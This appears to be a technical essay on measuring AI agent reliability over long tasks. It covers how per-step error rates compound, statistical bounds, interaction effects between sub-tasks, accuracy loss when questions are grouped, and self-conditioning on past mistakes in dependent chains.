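If an agent passes a sub-task 300 times without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. With an error rate of *e*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *e*)^300, which is 5% when *e* is about 1%. If the full task repeats this sub-task 100 times, an error rate of 1% gives a success rate of 0.99^100, or 37%. An agent with a perfect score on the sub-task could therefore fail nearly two-thirds of full runs, even with no interaction effects.

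| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Lowest success rate over 100 steps within that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 90% |

The same problem arises with software that reads invoices and bank statements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) puts the number of clean trials needed for a bound of 0.1% at about 2,995. To guarantee a prediction of at least 90% for the whole, each step needs about 28 times as many clean runs as there are steps. Separate 95% bounds also don't combine into a joint 95% bound. With twenty sub-tasks and independent bounds, the chance that all twenty hold could be as low as 36%.

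These figures assume that the runs are independent. Three hundred attempts at the same Lisbon trip show a lot about that trip but little about others, and a hundred invoices from one supplier may all have the same confusing layout. Wan and colleagues had 55 runs per model on their longest chains, but only eleven simulated worlds. They calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should be. Dropping sub-tasks that the agent failed in the same set of runs would also make the remaining scores too high.

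The evaluator also needs enough full runs, and often more of these than of the separate tests. Peng and colleagues measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one. Its approximate variance is

(1 − *q*₁)/(*m*₁*q*₁) + … + (1 − *q*ₙ)/(*m*ₙ*q*ₙ) + (1 − *P*ₐ)/(*m*ₐ*P*ₐ)

where each *m* is the number of runs behind a rate and *P*ₐ is the actual success rate of the whole. Take the agent that completes each of four sub-tasks 90% of the time and the full trip 30% of the time. With 100 runs of each, the predicted rate is 2.2 times the actual one, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.0. With only ten runs of each, it runs from about 0.8 to 6, which includes no interaction at all. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the full runs, because success is rarer there. The formula assumes that all the estimates are independent. Where they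 use the same instances, Peng and colleagues recommend resampling complete tasks to get the interval.

### Gaps without interaction, and interactions without a gap

Even accurate average scores can give a false prediction if some instances are harder than others. Suppose an agent completes every step correctly on half of the instances and 98% of steps on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, which predicts that it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). It actually completes all the easy instances and 13% of the hard ones (0.98^100), or 57% overall. The difference arises because errors are concentrated in half the instances, not because the steps help one another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) similarly notes that if some tasks in a collection are harder per minute of work than others, overall success falls more slowly with length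 than a constant failure rate implies.

Differences between instances can also make the score for the whole task lower than predicted. Suppose half the trips are to large cities, which have simple flight connections and confusing hotel listings, and half are to small towns, which have the reverse. The agent completes the easy booking every time and the hard one half the time. It averages 75% on each sub-task, so the predicted score for the whole trip is 56% (0.75 × 0.75). The actual score is only 50%, because every trip contains one hard booking.

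Such differences may persist when average scores are almost perfect. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models several school maths problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. They counted a version as failed only if the model's most common answer over repeated attempts was wrong. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Maths problems aren't agent tasks, but an agent that consistently mishandles one airline's date format would similarly have an error rate close to zero on average but high for anyone flying with that airline.

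This pattern can be used to reduce the number of tests needed to measure rare errors. Estimating an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about ten million random tests. Kim and colleagues instead used early failures to choose which versions to test next, then weighted each result by how often that version would come up at random. In the best case, this reduced the number of tests 156-fold.

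To allow for differences between instances, the evaluator should multiply the scores within each instance and then average the products. This needs many runs per instance. If every instance had a true step accuracy of 99% and the evaluator estimated each instance's accuracy from 50 attempts, around 60% of instances would show no errors by chance. The method would then predict a score of about 65% for 100 steps, when the correct figure is 37%. A statistical model that estimates how much the instances differ beyond chance can correct for this.

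Recovery from errors also raises the result, so it can hide a harmful interaction. Suppose an agent gets the flight right in 90% of runs and the hotel right in 90% when each is tested alone, which predicts 81% success for the whole trip. In full runs, the agent corrects half of its wrong flight dates while filling in the hotel form, which raises flight success to 95%. But the pages of fares in its context reduce hotel success to 85%. The trip then succeeds in 0.95 × 0.85 of runs, or about 81%. An evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that the sub-tasks were independent. Similarly, in *APIFlow-Bench*, the predicted and actual rates for chains of two sub-tasks differed by only 0.1 points overall, but Wan and colleagues found large gaps in individual worlds, which cancelled out. Evaluators can detect such cancellation by scoring each sub-task within the full run and each group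 of instances separately.

### Adding or multiplying

Whether two sub-tasks interact, and in which direction, can depend on whether the evaluator adds or multiplies their effects. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of full runs. When the evaluator replaces its flight booking with a correct one, success rises to 60%, and replacing only the hotel booking also gives 60%. With both replaced, the agent succeeds on 85% of runs. Each repair alone adds 20 percentage points, so adding the gains predicts 80%. The actual result is 5 points higher, which suggests a helpful interaction. But each repair alone also multiplies success by 1.5, so multiplying the gains predicts 90%. The actual result is 5 points below that, which suggests a harmful interaction.

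The same problem arises in epidemiology. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.5% for those with both exposures. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline risk predicts about 1.5% for the last group, while multiplying the baseline by the two separate risk ratios predicts about 5.8%. The actual risk lies between the two predictions. If both factors have any effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, so saying only that two factors interact conveys very little.

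Multiplication is the right choice for testing whether required sub-tasks are independent. If the agent must complete the flight, the hotel and everything else, and these are independent, the overall success rate is the product of their three success rates. Perfecting the flight raises its rate to 1, which multiplies the total by the same amount regardless of the hotel's rate. In the example, the flight and hotel rates would each be two-thirds and the remaining rate 0.9, giving 40% at the start and 90% with both repairs. The actual 85% is below that prediction, which is evidence of a small harmful interaction, given enough runs. Adding the separate gains would have predicted 80%, so independent sub-tasks would have seemed to help each other by 10 points. *Annual Research Review*, on disorders of brain development, also chooses multiplication when causes act in successive stages and the aim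 is to understand the mechanism.

Multiplying failure rates is correct when the parts are independent substitutes, such as two booking sites where only one has to work. But for the trip, that calculation would predict a 27% failure rate after both repairs, so the actual 15% would look like a large benefit.

Addition is better for deciding where to spend effort. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The first group has the larger ratio, but treating the second cures five extra people instead of three. A developer choosing between repairs likewise needs to know how many more trips will succeed after each one. Fixing the hotel gains 25 successful trips in every hundred if the flight is already fixed, and 20 if it isn't.

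The ranking of two agents can depend on whether their predicted and actual success rates are compared by subtraction or division. Suppose one agent has a predicted success rate of 66% and an actual rate of 30%, while another has 20% and 8%. By subtraction, the first agent loses more trips to factors the prediction omits, 36 in every hundred against 12. By division, the second agent does worse, because it achieves only 40% of its predicted successes, compared with 45% for the first.

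## Giving a model unrelated tasks together

When an agent does worse on the Lisbon trip than its separate scores predict, the cause could be the shared budget, a wrong date copied from one booking to another, or having four things to do at once. An evaluator can rule out the first two causes by giving a model tasks that share nothing but the prompt, such as ten science questions on different topics. No answer depends on any other, so if the model gets each question right less often in the group than it does alone, combining the questions has made them harder.

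### Choosing tasks the model can already solve

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, ran this test on eight sets of questions, from one-word factual questions to competition mathematics. They used seven open-weight models and Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all three solo attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions from the same set into one prompt and asked for all the answers in order. For the baseline, they ran each question alone again instead of reusing the three solo attempts.

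The new solo runs matter because some questions pass the selection by luck. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. It will answer about 86% of the easier questions and 22% of the harder ones correctly in all three attempts. The model scored 100% on these questions during selection, but its true accuracy on them is about 88%. An evaluator who compared the grouped score with 100% would find a 12-point loss even if grouping had no effect.

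### How much accuracy falls

On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten questions at once. Models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Accuracy fell on every set except the one-word questions and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of common sense. A 7-point loss is serious if a task needs all ten answers to be correct. If accuracy fell from 97% to 90% and errors were independent, the chance of ten correct answers would drop from 74% to 35%.

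Li and colleagues also put questions into random groups of six without selecting the ones each model could solve. The table shows averages across the models.

| Question set | Tokens per question alone | Change in tokens in groups of six | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5,802 | −61% | −10.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 3,329 | −42% | −5.7 |
| Integrals | 2,416 | −61% | −2.5 |
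| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1,188 | −68% | −7.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 952 | −57% | −2.3 |
| StrategyQA | 503 | −68% | +2.4 |
| OneWordQA | 349 | −63% | +1.9 |

The OneWordQA average leaves out one model, a distilled version of Qwen3 8B. Its score fell from 81.5% to 28.6% because it often didn't follow the required answer format when given several questions. The same model produced most of the unreadable answers on MMLU-Redux, so formatting also explains part of the loss there. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake these formatting errors for a loss of knowledge.

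In these unselected groups, Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on GPQA-Diamond. This may be partly because the groups were smaller, but the choice of questions probably matters too. A model has almost no room to improve on a question it has solved three times out of three, while its results on one it usually fails can get better or worse. The selected questions are therefore useful for testing whether grouping can break a skill the model already has, and the unselected ones for measuring the net effect on a benchmark score.

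That net effect can even be positive. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan et al., 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to fifteen questions at a time from the same benchmark. Reasoning tokens per question fell by 76%, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, with gains on GPQA. When given one question at a time, the models sometimes failed because they kept rechecking an answer until they ran out of tokens, and grouping prevented this. The individual results are imprecise because each benchmark had 100 questions, which gives a score of 80% a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

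### Less thinking for each question

Reasoning models write out their working in "thinking tokens" before they answer. Li and colleagues tagged each question and told the models to name the tag whenever they turned to that question, so the researchers could count the thinking tokens used on each. When the open models were given *k* questions together, they used roughly *k*^−0.54 times as many thinking tokens on each question as when they were given it alone. This is about 55% as many for three questions, 29% for ten and 20% for twenty.

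Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget because nobody told the models to think less. The total isn't fixed, since ten questions together still get nearly three times as much thinking as one question alone. The exponent is a median, and Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open models, cut its thinking less. Its median exponent was −0.15, so it kept about 71% of its thinking per question in groups of ten.

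Questions that took a lot of thinking when asked alone lost about the same proportion of their tokens as questions that took little. This would explain why the easy sets in the table lose so many tokens but no accuracy. A model can recall a capital city without most of the 349 tokens it writes, but it may need nearly all of the 6,000 it writes on a chemistry problem.

Li and colleagues call a question fragile if a model answers it less accurately in a group than alone. For a given model, largely the same questions are fragile each time. After correction for measurement noise, the accuracy losses in groups of different sizes had a correlation of 0.81 within a model. The groupings and the order changed between tests, so a question's fragility seems to depend little on which other questions accompany it. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24. An evaluator can therefore find a model's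 fragile sub-tasks by testing it on a few groups, but can't assume that another model will have the same ones.

### Whether shorter thinking causes the loss

To test this, Li and colleagues gave the open models one question at a time and limited their thinking on each. The limit was the amount of thinking the question had received in a group, plus a share of the general overhead. When a model reached the limit, they ended its thinking and made it answer. Accuracy fell, generally most on the questions that needed long reasoning, as it had in the groups. So cutting thinking is enough to produce this pattern of losses.

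This doesn't show that shorter thinking caused all of the loss in the groups. The forced limit hurt performance more than grouping did, probably because it stopped the model in the middle of its work, whereas in a group the model ends its reasoning on its own. A more direct test would keep the other questions in the prompt and restore the missing thinking.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, ran a similar test with irrelevant text in place of other questions. When they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before an Olympiad-level maths problem, Qwen3.5-27B's thinking fell from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. On easier problems, which they examined more closely, models took almost as long as before to reach a first answer but then did much less checking.

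They then trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to reason at its usual length despite irrelevant text. Before the training, placing 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before each problem shortened its reasoning to 60% of the usual length and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. After the training, its reasoning stayed at 91% of the usual length, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Restoring the length of the reasoning therefore recovered none of the lost accuracy. With Shakespeare as the irrelevant text, restoring the length reduced the loss only from 3.1 to 2.3 points.

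Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B used more thinking per problem when it had two problems to solve (20,165 tokens) than when it had one problem after the Shakespeare, but its accuracy was lower, at 62.4%. If accuracy depended only on the amount of thinking, it should have been higher with two problems.

Li and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B at three stages of its training and found that grouping tasks shortened its thinking by similar amounts at each stage. But after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model lost much less accuracy than at the earlier stages. Shorter thinking probably explains part of the accuracy loss, but how well a model uses its thinking must matter too.

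### Many items or a lot of text

The loss could also be an ordinary effect of the longer context that ten questions create. Li and colleagues note that responses rarely came near the limit. For ten GPQA-Diamond questions, they averaged 8,900 tokens, or 8% of the space available. This rules out truncated answers as the cause, but length could still have a milder effect. Rodionov and colleagues found that even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18%.

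In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of the amount of text. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 simple items, such as film reviews, and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive reviews. Every model had classified every item correctly when given each one separately. With 1,000 items or more, no model got the combined answer right in more than 40% of attempts. Adding filler that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length, and among prompts with the same number of items, length hardly mattered.

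These results are good evidence that extra text does little harm to easy items. They are weaker evidence that having many items makes each one harder, because a single error can make an exact count of 1,000 reviews wrong. A model that classified each review correctly 99.9% of the time would get all of them right in only 37% of attempts, even if the other reviews made none of them harder to classify. Some errors would cancel out in the count, but the model could also add up correct classifications wrongly, which Chen and colleagues found was a common mistake.

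Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text hurt accuracy on the Olympiad problems, mostly on the medium and hard ones. This fits the results for grouped questions, where accuracy didn't drop on sets that needed little reasoning.

### The order of the tasks

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models by giving them several problems in one prompt. Accuracy was higher on problems near the start of the prompt, and the models did better when the easy problems came first. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped some of the later problems.

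The effect can be large when the model has a stated limit. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, each with a points value, and gave models a single token budget for the whole exam. On twenty-question exams, the five models run locally did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, mostly the early ones, largely regardless of their points value. When the easy questions were worth the most, two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hardest questions first than with the easiest first. Compared with giving the questions one at a time with equal shares of the budget, the shared budget raised scores slightly on five-question exams but lowered them by 5 points on twenty-question exams.

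Without a stated budget, Li and colleagues found only a weak effect of position, and none in Qwen3.8 27B. Chen and colleagues saw little change when they shuffled their items, but that is a weak test because the original order was also random, so hard items were about as likely to fall near the end before the shuffle as after it. Pan and colleagues used a better method, putting every question in every position once.

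### Unrelated tasks as a control

The independence prediction can therefore be too high even when the sub-tasks are unrelated. If a model scores below the prediction on a long task made of easy parts, the cause may be the number of parts rather than any relation between them.

Unrelated tasks can help separate the effect of having several things to do from effects particular to the task. On the Lisbon trip, the agent's predicted success rate was 66% and its actual rate was 30%. The evaluator could give it four similar sub-tasks in one run, each for a different traveller with a separate budget. If the agent completes all four in 55% of runs, about 11 points of the shortfall come from having four things to do, and the other 25 come from features of the trip, such as the shared budget.

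Part of the loss may also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at medium effort and don't report results for it at a higher setting. More effort may not fully prevent the loss. In the experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b ran at extra-high effort and still halved its thinking after the Shakespeare. They also told three models to use maximum effort in the prompt, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in two of them, but all three still shortened their thinking. An evaluator should therefore report the effort setting and the tokens used on each sub-task, and repeat the test at the highest setting before concluding that a model can't handle the combination.

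None of these experiments involved an agent. The models had no tools, and in most cases they saw all the questions at once and answered them in a single response. An agent works through its sub-tasks over many calls, can think again at each one, and sees the results of its actions. The setting closest to an agent's was a chat in which the model first solved an unrelated problem. Gemini 3 Flash's thinking on GPQA-Diamond fell by 74% in this setting, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that an agent's accumulated history also shortens its thinking, and they suggest handing demanding steps to a second agent with an empty context, but they haven't tested either idea. The questions in their groups also didn't depend on each other's answers, whereas later steps in a long-horizon task depend on earlier ones.

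## Chaining dependent steps

In a dependent chain, each step uses the result of an earlier one. Unlike with unrelated questions, the agent has to carry results forward, such as the date its flight lands in Lisbon, and a mistake in one of them affects later steps, as when a wrong flight date ends up in the hotel form.

An evaluator who compares every result with the correct one will count that single mistake several times. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) avoid this by dividing wrong answers into three kinds: miscalculations; missing-input errors, where the model could no longer see a result it needed; and cascade errors, where it calculated correctly from a result that was already wrong. In one 64-step chain of sums, with a limit on how many earlier results the model could see, 19 errors came from missing inputs, 26 were cascade errors, and none were miscalculations.

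### Early work on short chains

Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts in sequence. The models often failed even when they knew both facts, a problem they called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap persists in newer models on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author from its title. The gap was smaller in larger models and in models that reason before answering. When the models got both links right separately, GPT-4o still failed the combination 49% of the time and the reasoning model o4-mini 18%. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested longer calculations and found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They argued that such models match patterns from their training instead of learning the procedure,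 and that their errors accumulate exponentially as problems grow. Later models have completed chains of well over a hundred dependent steps, so the limits are less strict than those results suggested.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) builds chains from competition maths problems by making a number in each later problem depend on the previous answer. A run counts as correct only if every answer is right. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of chains of five. If the problems had no effect on one another, it would have solved about 51% of the chains (0.873^5). Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 29% of these chains, compared with a predicted 67%. On chains of 2024 problems, it solved 69%, close to the predicted 72%.

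The links caused few errors. Most were in solving individual problems, and models often stopped before the end of the chain. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from putting several problems in one prompt, since Li and colleagues found a shortfall even when the questions were unrelated. To measure what the links add, an evaluator would have to compare each chain with the same problems in the same order but without the links.

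### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail long tasks because they can't reason or because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan. In their running-total task, the prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The model gets the plan as one word per turn and the knowledge it needs from the dictionary, so it only has to carry out the plan. In the main comparison, it had to answer without writing out any working.

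Suppose the first three words are worth 40, −15 and 60, so the correct totals are 40, 25 and 85. A model answers 40, 35 and 95. Its second answer is wrong, but on the third turn it correctly adds 60 to its own previous total. Turn accuracy counts the third turn as correct because it ignores inherited errors. Task accuracy counts only runs with no mistakes so far, so this run fails from the second turn onwards. Step accuracy applies the same rule as turn accuracy to each lookup and addition. The two measures are identical when each turn has one word, but a turn with ten words contains ten steps.

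As noted earlier, Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its task accuracy at 15 turns was below 50%. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. At 1% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes in 15 turns.

Some of the errors came from formatting. About 10% of replies broke the required format, and the share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which wrote out the sum in the space reserved for the answer.

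### Testing the operations separately

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues report what is probably the clearest direct test of whether easy operations stay easy in combination. They gave models three simpler tasks over many turns: looking up a word's number, adding two numbers from the prompt, and keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly. Models stayed almost perfect at lookup alone and addition alone. Their accuracy declined slowly on the running total and declined most on the full task.

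The models can therefore do both operations and keep doing them as the conversation grows, so neither a missing skill nor a large number of turns alone explains the failures. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is managing state, which here means keeping the total up to date while looking up numbers.

The experiment is one condition short of the four-task test that Sternberg describes, however:

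| | Prompt gives the next number | Model looks up the next number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt gives the previous total | Almost perfect | No test |
| Model carries the total | Declines slowly | Declines most |

The missing test would give the model a total and a word and ask for the new total. If models did badly on that too, the extra decline in the full task might come from doing two operations in one reply, whether or not the model had to carry the total. This is plausible because the models couldn't write out their working, and all of them failed without thinking when they received two words per turn instead of one.

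The additions also become harder than they were at the start, because after 100 turns the total is typically several hundred above or below zero. A fair test of addition alone would need numbers of that size.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to call them in order and pass four numbers along correctly. With the main provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. In the failed runs, the model had passed on a wrong number, skipped or repeated calls, or stopped early. So keeping track of state can be difficult even when the model has no arithmetic to do. Another 71 runs produced no code, and counting them as failures would lower the success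 rate from 62% to 20%, though some were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

Other states are easy to carry. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 entries with thinking turned off. For each entry, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and recognise whether the entry had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 20 runs. But when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each entry, the model got the counter wrong in all 20 runs. Its additions were about as accurate as before, so testing only the additions would not have revealed the failure. The difficulty of carrying a state seems to depend on how hard each update is and what comes between updates.

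Serval's results also show how far a single error can spread. With the irrelevant text, the chance of a first counter error was about 0.7% per entry, but 63% of all counter values were wrong because the model usually kept counting from the wrong number. The original scoring gave each line only one label, so a wrong counter could hide an addition error on the same line. Serval replaced it with a separate score for each part.

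### Whether old mistakes cause new ones

A mistake may also make new mistakes more likely. In the main comparison by Sinha and colleagues, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even though this measure ignores inherited errors. As the context grew longer, it also accumulated more of the model's mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the number of earlier turns constant.

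With no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context, though the larger totals may have contributed. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Neither the length of the history nor the size of the totals can easily explain this further drop.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history increased. One possible reason is that language models learn to predict likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

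The artificial histories could contain far more errors than a model would normally make. They are good evidence that self-conditioning exists, but they don't show how much it matters in an ordinary run.

### What a rising error rate changes

Self-conditioning violates the assumption behind *p*^*t* that the error rate is the same at every step. Suppose one agent always gets 1% of steps wrong. Another agent's error rate starts at 1% but rises to 5% after its first mistake and 10% after its second. The table shows how often each would complete 100 steps with at most a given number of mistakes.

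| Mistakes allowed | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One | 74% | 46% |
| Two | 92% | 51% |

The agents are equally likely to finish without a mistake, because the higher error rates apply only after the first one. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The first mistakes must have another cause, such as having to carry the total. Self-conditioning matters much more when a task tolerates a few mistakes or gives the agent a chance to repair them.

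It can also mislead an evaluator who estimates *p* from full runs. The agent with the rising rate makes 3.75 mistakes per run on average, so its average step accuracy is about 96%. Raising that to the 100th power predicts that about 2% of runs will have no mistakes, but the true figure is 37%. The correct prediction uses the hazard, which is the chance of an error at the next step given no errors so far.

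Errors don't always make further errors more likely. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that some models' mistakes with difficult carries in long additions fit the simple formula, as though the chance of error at each carry were independent of the others.

### Thinking and the history

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or that deleting the thinking from earlier turns may have helped them approach each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning, since Gemma 3 models that reasoned this way still self-conditioned when artificial reasoning traces stayed in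 their history.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped models without thinking. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, but an agent booking a trip this way would lose the price of its flights. Asking models to check their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. It hardly helped Qwen3's thinking models.

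Deleting old thinking can hurt performance on other tasks. When Pai and Xian removed gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from its context, its success on the MD5 task collapsed. Putting the same text in ordinary messages didn't help, so missing information can't be the only reason. The model may rely on having its reasoning in the format it learned in training. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), two small Qwen3 models did about 3–5% better on multi-turn tool use when the harness kept their earlier thinking. Evaluators should therefore treat the handling of old thinking as a test condition and keep it the same for the sub-tasks and the full task.

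Errors can also repeat within a single stretch of thinking. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that derived the same wrong condition several times before identifying the mistake. The Qwen3 result concerns wrong answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't rule this out.

### From running totals to agents

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Its steps are synthetic and all alike, whereas an agent in the real world may choose among many actions of varying difficulty. The task also has only one correct path, so a model that uses the wrong word will almost certainly get the wrong total. A travel agent, by contrast, could book the hotel before the flights and still produce a good trip.

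Their task accuracy also gives no credit for self-correction, and turn accuracy can penalise it. In the earlier example, the model answered 35 when the total was 25. If it corrected itself on the next turn and gave the true total of 85, turn accuracy would mark that answer wrong, because 35 plus 60 is 95. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on chains of tasks and found that the ability to recover from mistakes was only partly correlated with the ability to avoid them. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing only moderately long chains.

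Agents' mistakes can also change their environment. Editing the transcript corrects a wrong running total, which exists only in the conversation, but it doesn't undo a wrong hotel booking. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 take over. They measured what share of the next two or three outstanding values ended up correct. The share was 66% with a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. In another condition, they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the environment. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%. A clean history might prevent self-conditioning, but here it also hid a mistake that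 still needed fixing.

Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning occurs in agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled what happened in about 48% of those on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These rough estimates include cases where an agent blamed the wrong cause for a problem, as the vending-machine agents did when a delivery was late. In such cases it's hard to tell whether one mistake led to the next or the same weakness caused both.

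### Newer models

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words thinking models could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Grok 4 384. These figures are dated, because newer models have replaced all three. This is also a different kind of test, because a model that receives all the words at once can add them in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, where order matters, and thinking again helped substantially.

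Newer models still do worse on longer dependent chains. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how a program's running time grows with its input when each stage processes the output of the one before. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, and Kimi-K3's from 63.8% to 38.8%. These declines are much smaller than *p*^*t* would predict, since 0.688^10 is about 2%. Perhaps some problems are much harder than others, or some mistakes don't affect the final answer. The small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, but almost all its failures on the longer chains were timeouts, so a larger budget might have changed that result.

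*ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. The model's score declined least in the Codex CLI harness, so the decline depends partly on the harness. The benchmark compares different tasks grouped by length, and the longer ones may contain harder steps.

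## Making a task longer while keeping its first steps the same

An evaluator can study the effect of length without comparing different tasks by making a short and a long version of the same instance with identical early steps, then scoring both at the same checkpoint. For example, the short version might end at step 24 and the long one at step 48, with both scored at step 24.

If the agent gets those 24 steps right less often in the long version, the steps themselves can't be the reason. That result would also contradict the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a shorter one. Researchers need this assumption when they use tasks of different lengths to infer how an agent's error rate changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests the assumption directly and proves that violations of it usually can't be detected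 from success rates on whole tasks.

The comparison detects effects of length only if they appear by step 24. An agent that works in order reaches that step before doing any of the extra work, so a lower score by then must come from what the longer task puts in the prompt or asks for at the start.

### Building the two versions

The two versions must have the same content, correct answers and scoring on the steps they share. The evaluator must also assign versions to instances without looking at how well the agent does on those instances.

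Zhao used chains of arithmetic called nested linear maps. The prompt gives a starting value and two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. At each step, the model multiplies the previous value by the next number in list *a* and adds the next number in list *b*:

*x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ

If the starting value is 2 and the lists begin with 3 and 1, the first answer is 7. Every answer is between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic stays easy. The 24-step version uses the 48-step version's starting value and the first half of each of its lists.

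Instances also need to differ meaningfully, because fifty nearly identical instances provide little more information than one instance run many times. Zhao first tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the instances differed only in the labels on the discs. Under one setting, 68 of 148 failures began at the same move.

### The paired test on five instances

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs each of five task instances eight times at each length and counts the runs in which the first 24 steps are all correct.

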